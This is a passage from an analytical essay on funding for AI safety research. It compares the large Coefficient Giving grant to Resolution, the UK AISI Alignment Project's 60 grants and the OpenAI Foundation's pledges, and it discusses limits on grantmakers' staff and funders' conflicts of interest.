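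The conditions on the last $52 million protect Coefficient Giving from paying for staff and computers that Resolution can't use, but not from paying for research that produces nothing useful. A funder could have tied some of the money to a test of the automated work, such as how many planted errors the group catches in draft proofs. Resolution plans to seek larger sums only after showing that partly automated research succeeds, and has talked of preparing to raise at least ten times its initial target. The results of such a test would be much more useful to the next funder than a record of hiring.

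### Sixty teams or one

The Alignment Project spreads a smaller sum much more widely. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team strength, then invited 101 full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. The project had £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so the average grant would be £450,000 if all of it went to the first round.

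Resolution's grant is worth about £119 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution, more than four times the whole programme. Funding the 41 rejected finalists at the average rate would have cost about £18 million. Some may have been poor, but reviewers rank good proposals unreliably, so others were probably about as promising as the winners.

Sixty teams in fields from economics to learning theory are less likely to share one mistaken assumption than researchers in a single organisation. Resolution's case for a single large organisation is that important results may need ideas from several fields at once. For example, Timaeus's mathematics might show researchers when to intervene in a model's training, while debate might show them what behaviour to aim for. Separate groups that exchange ideas every six months would do so only six times in three years.

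Both arguments are plausible, and nobody has the data to choose between them. Resolution tries to combine the two approaches by giving a few research directors control over their own areas and hiring, but they all report to one person and began with one funder. The two programmes are also not fully independent, since several of Resolution's founders came from the team that ran the Alignment Project.

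### The OpenAI Foundation's pledges

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more money than either. At the end of 2025, its OpenAI holdings were worth about $167 billion, of which $140.2 billion was equity and the rest rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In 2024 it granted only $7.6 million, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 for alignment research at Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

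The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million in 2025. Observer reports that $40.5 million of this went to 208 community nonprofits, so safety research can have received very little. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) describes the foundation's later pledges, one of which has no time frame.

| Announced | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $25 billion, no deadline | Health and AI resilience |
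| March 2026 | At least $1 billion within a year | All programmes |
| April 2026 | $100 million | Life sciences and disease |
| June 2026 | $250 million | Jobs and the economy |
| June 2026 | Over $130 million, not yet final | AI resilience |
| October 2026 | $50 million | Community services, arts and local journalism |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added up. The $250 million figure comes from an interview with Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who heads the resilience programme, in Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted the article. The October sum is from the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

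"AI resilience" is much broader than alignment. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* includes biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people under the term. Only model safety concerns how AI systems behave, and it includes independent testing and industry standards as well as research. If the $130 million were split equally among the four areas, model safety would receive about $33 million, a fifth of the grant to Resolution. The foundation had not announced the actual split.

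The Chinese news site 钛媒体 reports in *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* (2026) that by December the foundation had approved $1 billion of commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. But readers can learn almost nothing about the budget for safety research from a headline about a $167 billion charity devoted to beneficial AI.

### What the field receives now

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Its 2026 post reported commitments of $352 million in August alone and forecast over $1 billion for the year. It counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million for the year so far. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts $1.8 billion from all philanthropic funders in 2026. If that total covers similar work to Coefficient Giving's forecast of over $1 billion, one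 organisation will direct more than half of it.

A commitment is a promise to pay, often over several years. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million over three for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Spread evenly, that $138 million would pay for about $58 million of work in the first year. Resolution's $160 million includes $52 million that it may never receive. Spending in 2026 is therefore probably well below commitments, so comparing a year of commitments with a year of company spending would be misleading.

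The growth also weakens an argument Coefficient Giving made in 2025 for more funders. It estimated that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limiting climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. The same climate giving would be only five to eight times $1.8 billion. The ratio was never a strong argument, because it doesn't show what another dollar would do in either field.

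Its other arguments have held up better. Some policy groups need donors who share their politics or nationality, and Good Ventures declines some projects that Coefficient Giving considers excellent. Many grantees also want no single donor to provide most of their funding, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give a dollar more.

### When people are scarcer than money

Several groups think AI safety is, in some respects, close to the limit of how much money it can use well. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is its own staff's time. Resolution points to a shortage of experienced researchers who could found organisations. EA Funds, which pools donations, has started a fund for early-stage projects because it expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive and thinks there are too few organisations to use it. The fund began with about $1 million.

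A grantmaker who can investigate 20 proposals a year has to make grants three times as large to give three times as much. This is roughly what has happened. Coefficient Giving says it made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of more than $20 million in 2026. Its typical grant now needs approval from one person besides the main investigator, and it approved $10 million for an institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. Speed is valuable if dangerous systems are only a few years away, but it leaves less time to find out why other funders said no. Larger grants also make mistakes more expensive, since a mistake in a $160 million grant costs as much as 160 mistakes in $1 million grants.

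More funding can raise salaries faster than it adds researchers. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to pay more so that they can compete for staff. A higher salary adds a researcher to the field when it brings someone over from building AI products, but when it attracts someone from another safety group, the field pays more for the same work. A funder that counts new hires at each grantee will record a success in both cases.

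Computing power is easier to buy. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers cost $4 an hour, so $1 million pays for 250,000 hours of work. But if a person has to spend one hour checking every 100 hours of that work, the checking takes 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one specialist. Automation therefore helps most where a program can check the results, and funders already found that kind of work easiest to judge.

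If grantmakers are the scarcest resource, a new donor who only gives money to an existing funder adds less than one who also hires people to find and assess projects. In 2025 Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to act when better AI models made technical safety work more valuable. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been backing such work. A donor who had followed Coefficient Giving would have been slow too.

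### Funders with a stake in AI companies

Much of the money that safety groups expect depends on the value of AI companies. Resolution predicts an "enormous influx" from the OpenAI Foundation and from donors who will become rich when Anthropic's shares start trading. Coefficient Giving is preparing for this, but says it is unclear how much money will arrive and when. Shareholders often have to wait after a listing before they can sell, and they may then put the money in a charitable account for years or give it to global health instead.

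Share prices also change. In early November 2026, prospective buyers were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion for Anthropic, down from an earlier forecast of $1.5 trillion, according to *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026), by the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ. For every 1% of the company that donors had planned to give away, the drop removes $2 billion to $3 billion, more than all the philanthropic funding expected for AI safety in 2026. OpenAI had hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion and settled for $1.25 trillion. On the 26% stake that its foundation received in 2025, the difference is $39 billion, although the stake may have shrunk since then as OpenAI issued new shares.

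A serious AI accident could reduce these fortunes just when safety research was most needed. A safety group can guard against that by keeping a reserve or asking for several years of funding at once, and a foundation can sell some shares early. OpenAI's decision to delay its own listing makes selling harder.

The conflict of interest is more troubling than the volatility. Suppose a grant from the OpenAI Foundation paid for research that exposed a dangerous flaw and lowered OpenAI's value by 1%. A 26% stake would lose $3.25 billion, or 25 times the total value of the first resilience grants. There is no evidence that the foundation has chosen any grant to protect its shares, and it has reason to want flaws found before they cause a disaster. But it should not be the main funder of anyone who evaluates OpenAI's models. Donors with Anthropic shares have the same conflict over research that might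 embarrass Anthropic.

In 2016 Karnofsky argued that a hits-based funder should not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest, because the people who know a neglected subject best are often friends. He proposed disclosing such ties, looking for the best counterarguments, and consulting people outside the circle. When Open Philanthropy recommended its grant to OpenAI the next year, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that he was engaged to the sister of one of them. The disclosure was commendable, but it gave readers no independent way to judge the grant.

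Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, makes a broader criticism. She argues that money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, made a fringe fear of existential risk from AI look like a widespread concern. In 2023 she counted about half a billion dollars that these funders had given to groups concerned with this risk. Her tally is good evidence that a few donors built much of the field, and the donors' own figures confirm this, but it can't show that the fear is unfounded. Half a billion dollars over several years is also less than 5% of the $11 billion that OpenAI received in the first part of one funding round.

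That comparison answers the suggestion that safety advocates are unusually rich, but not the complaint that funding is concentrated. If one funder supports most of the organisations in a field, the people best qualified to criticise its choices work for its grantees, or hope to. Coefficient Giving could set aside 1% of the Resolution grant ($1.6 million) for a review in two years. Another funder would have to choose the reviewers, who would be mathematicians and engineers receiving no other money from Coefficient Giving.
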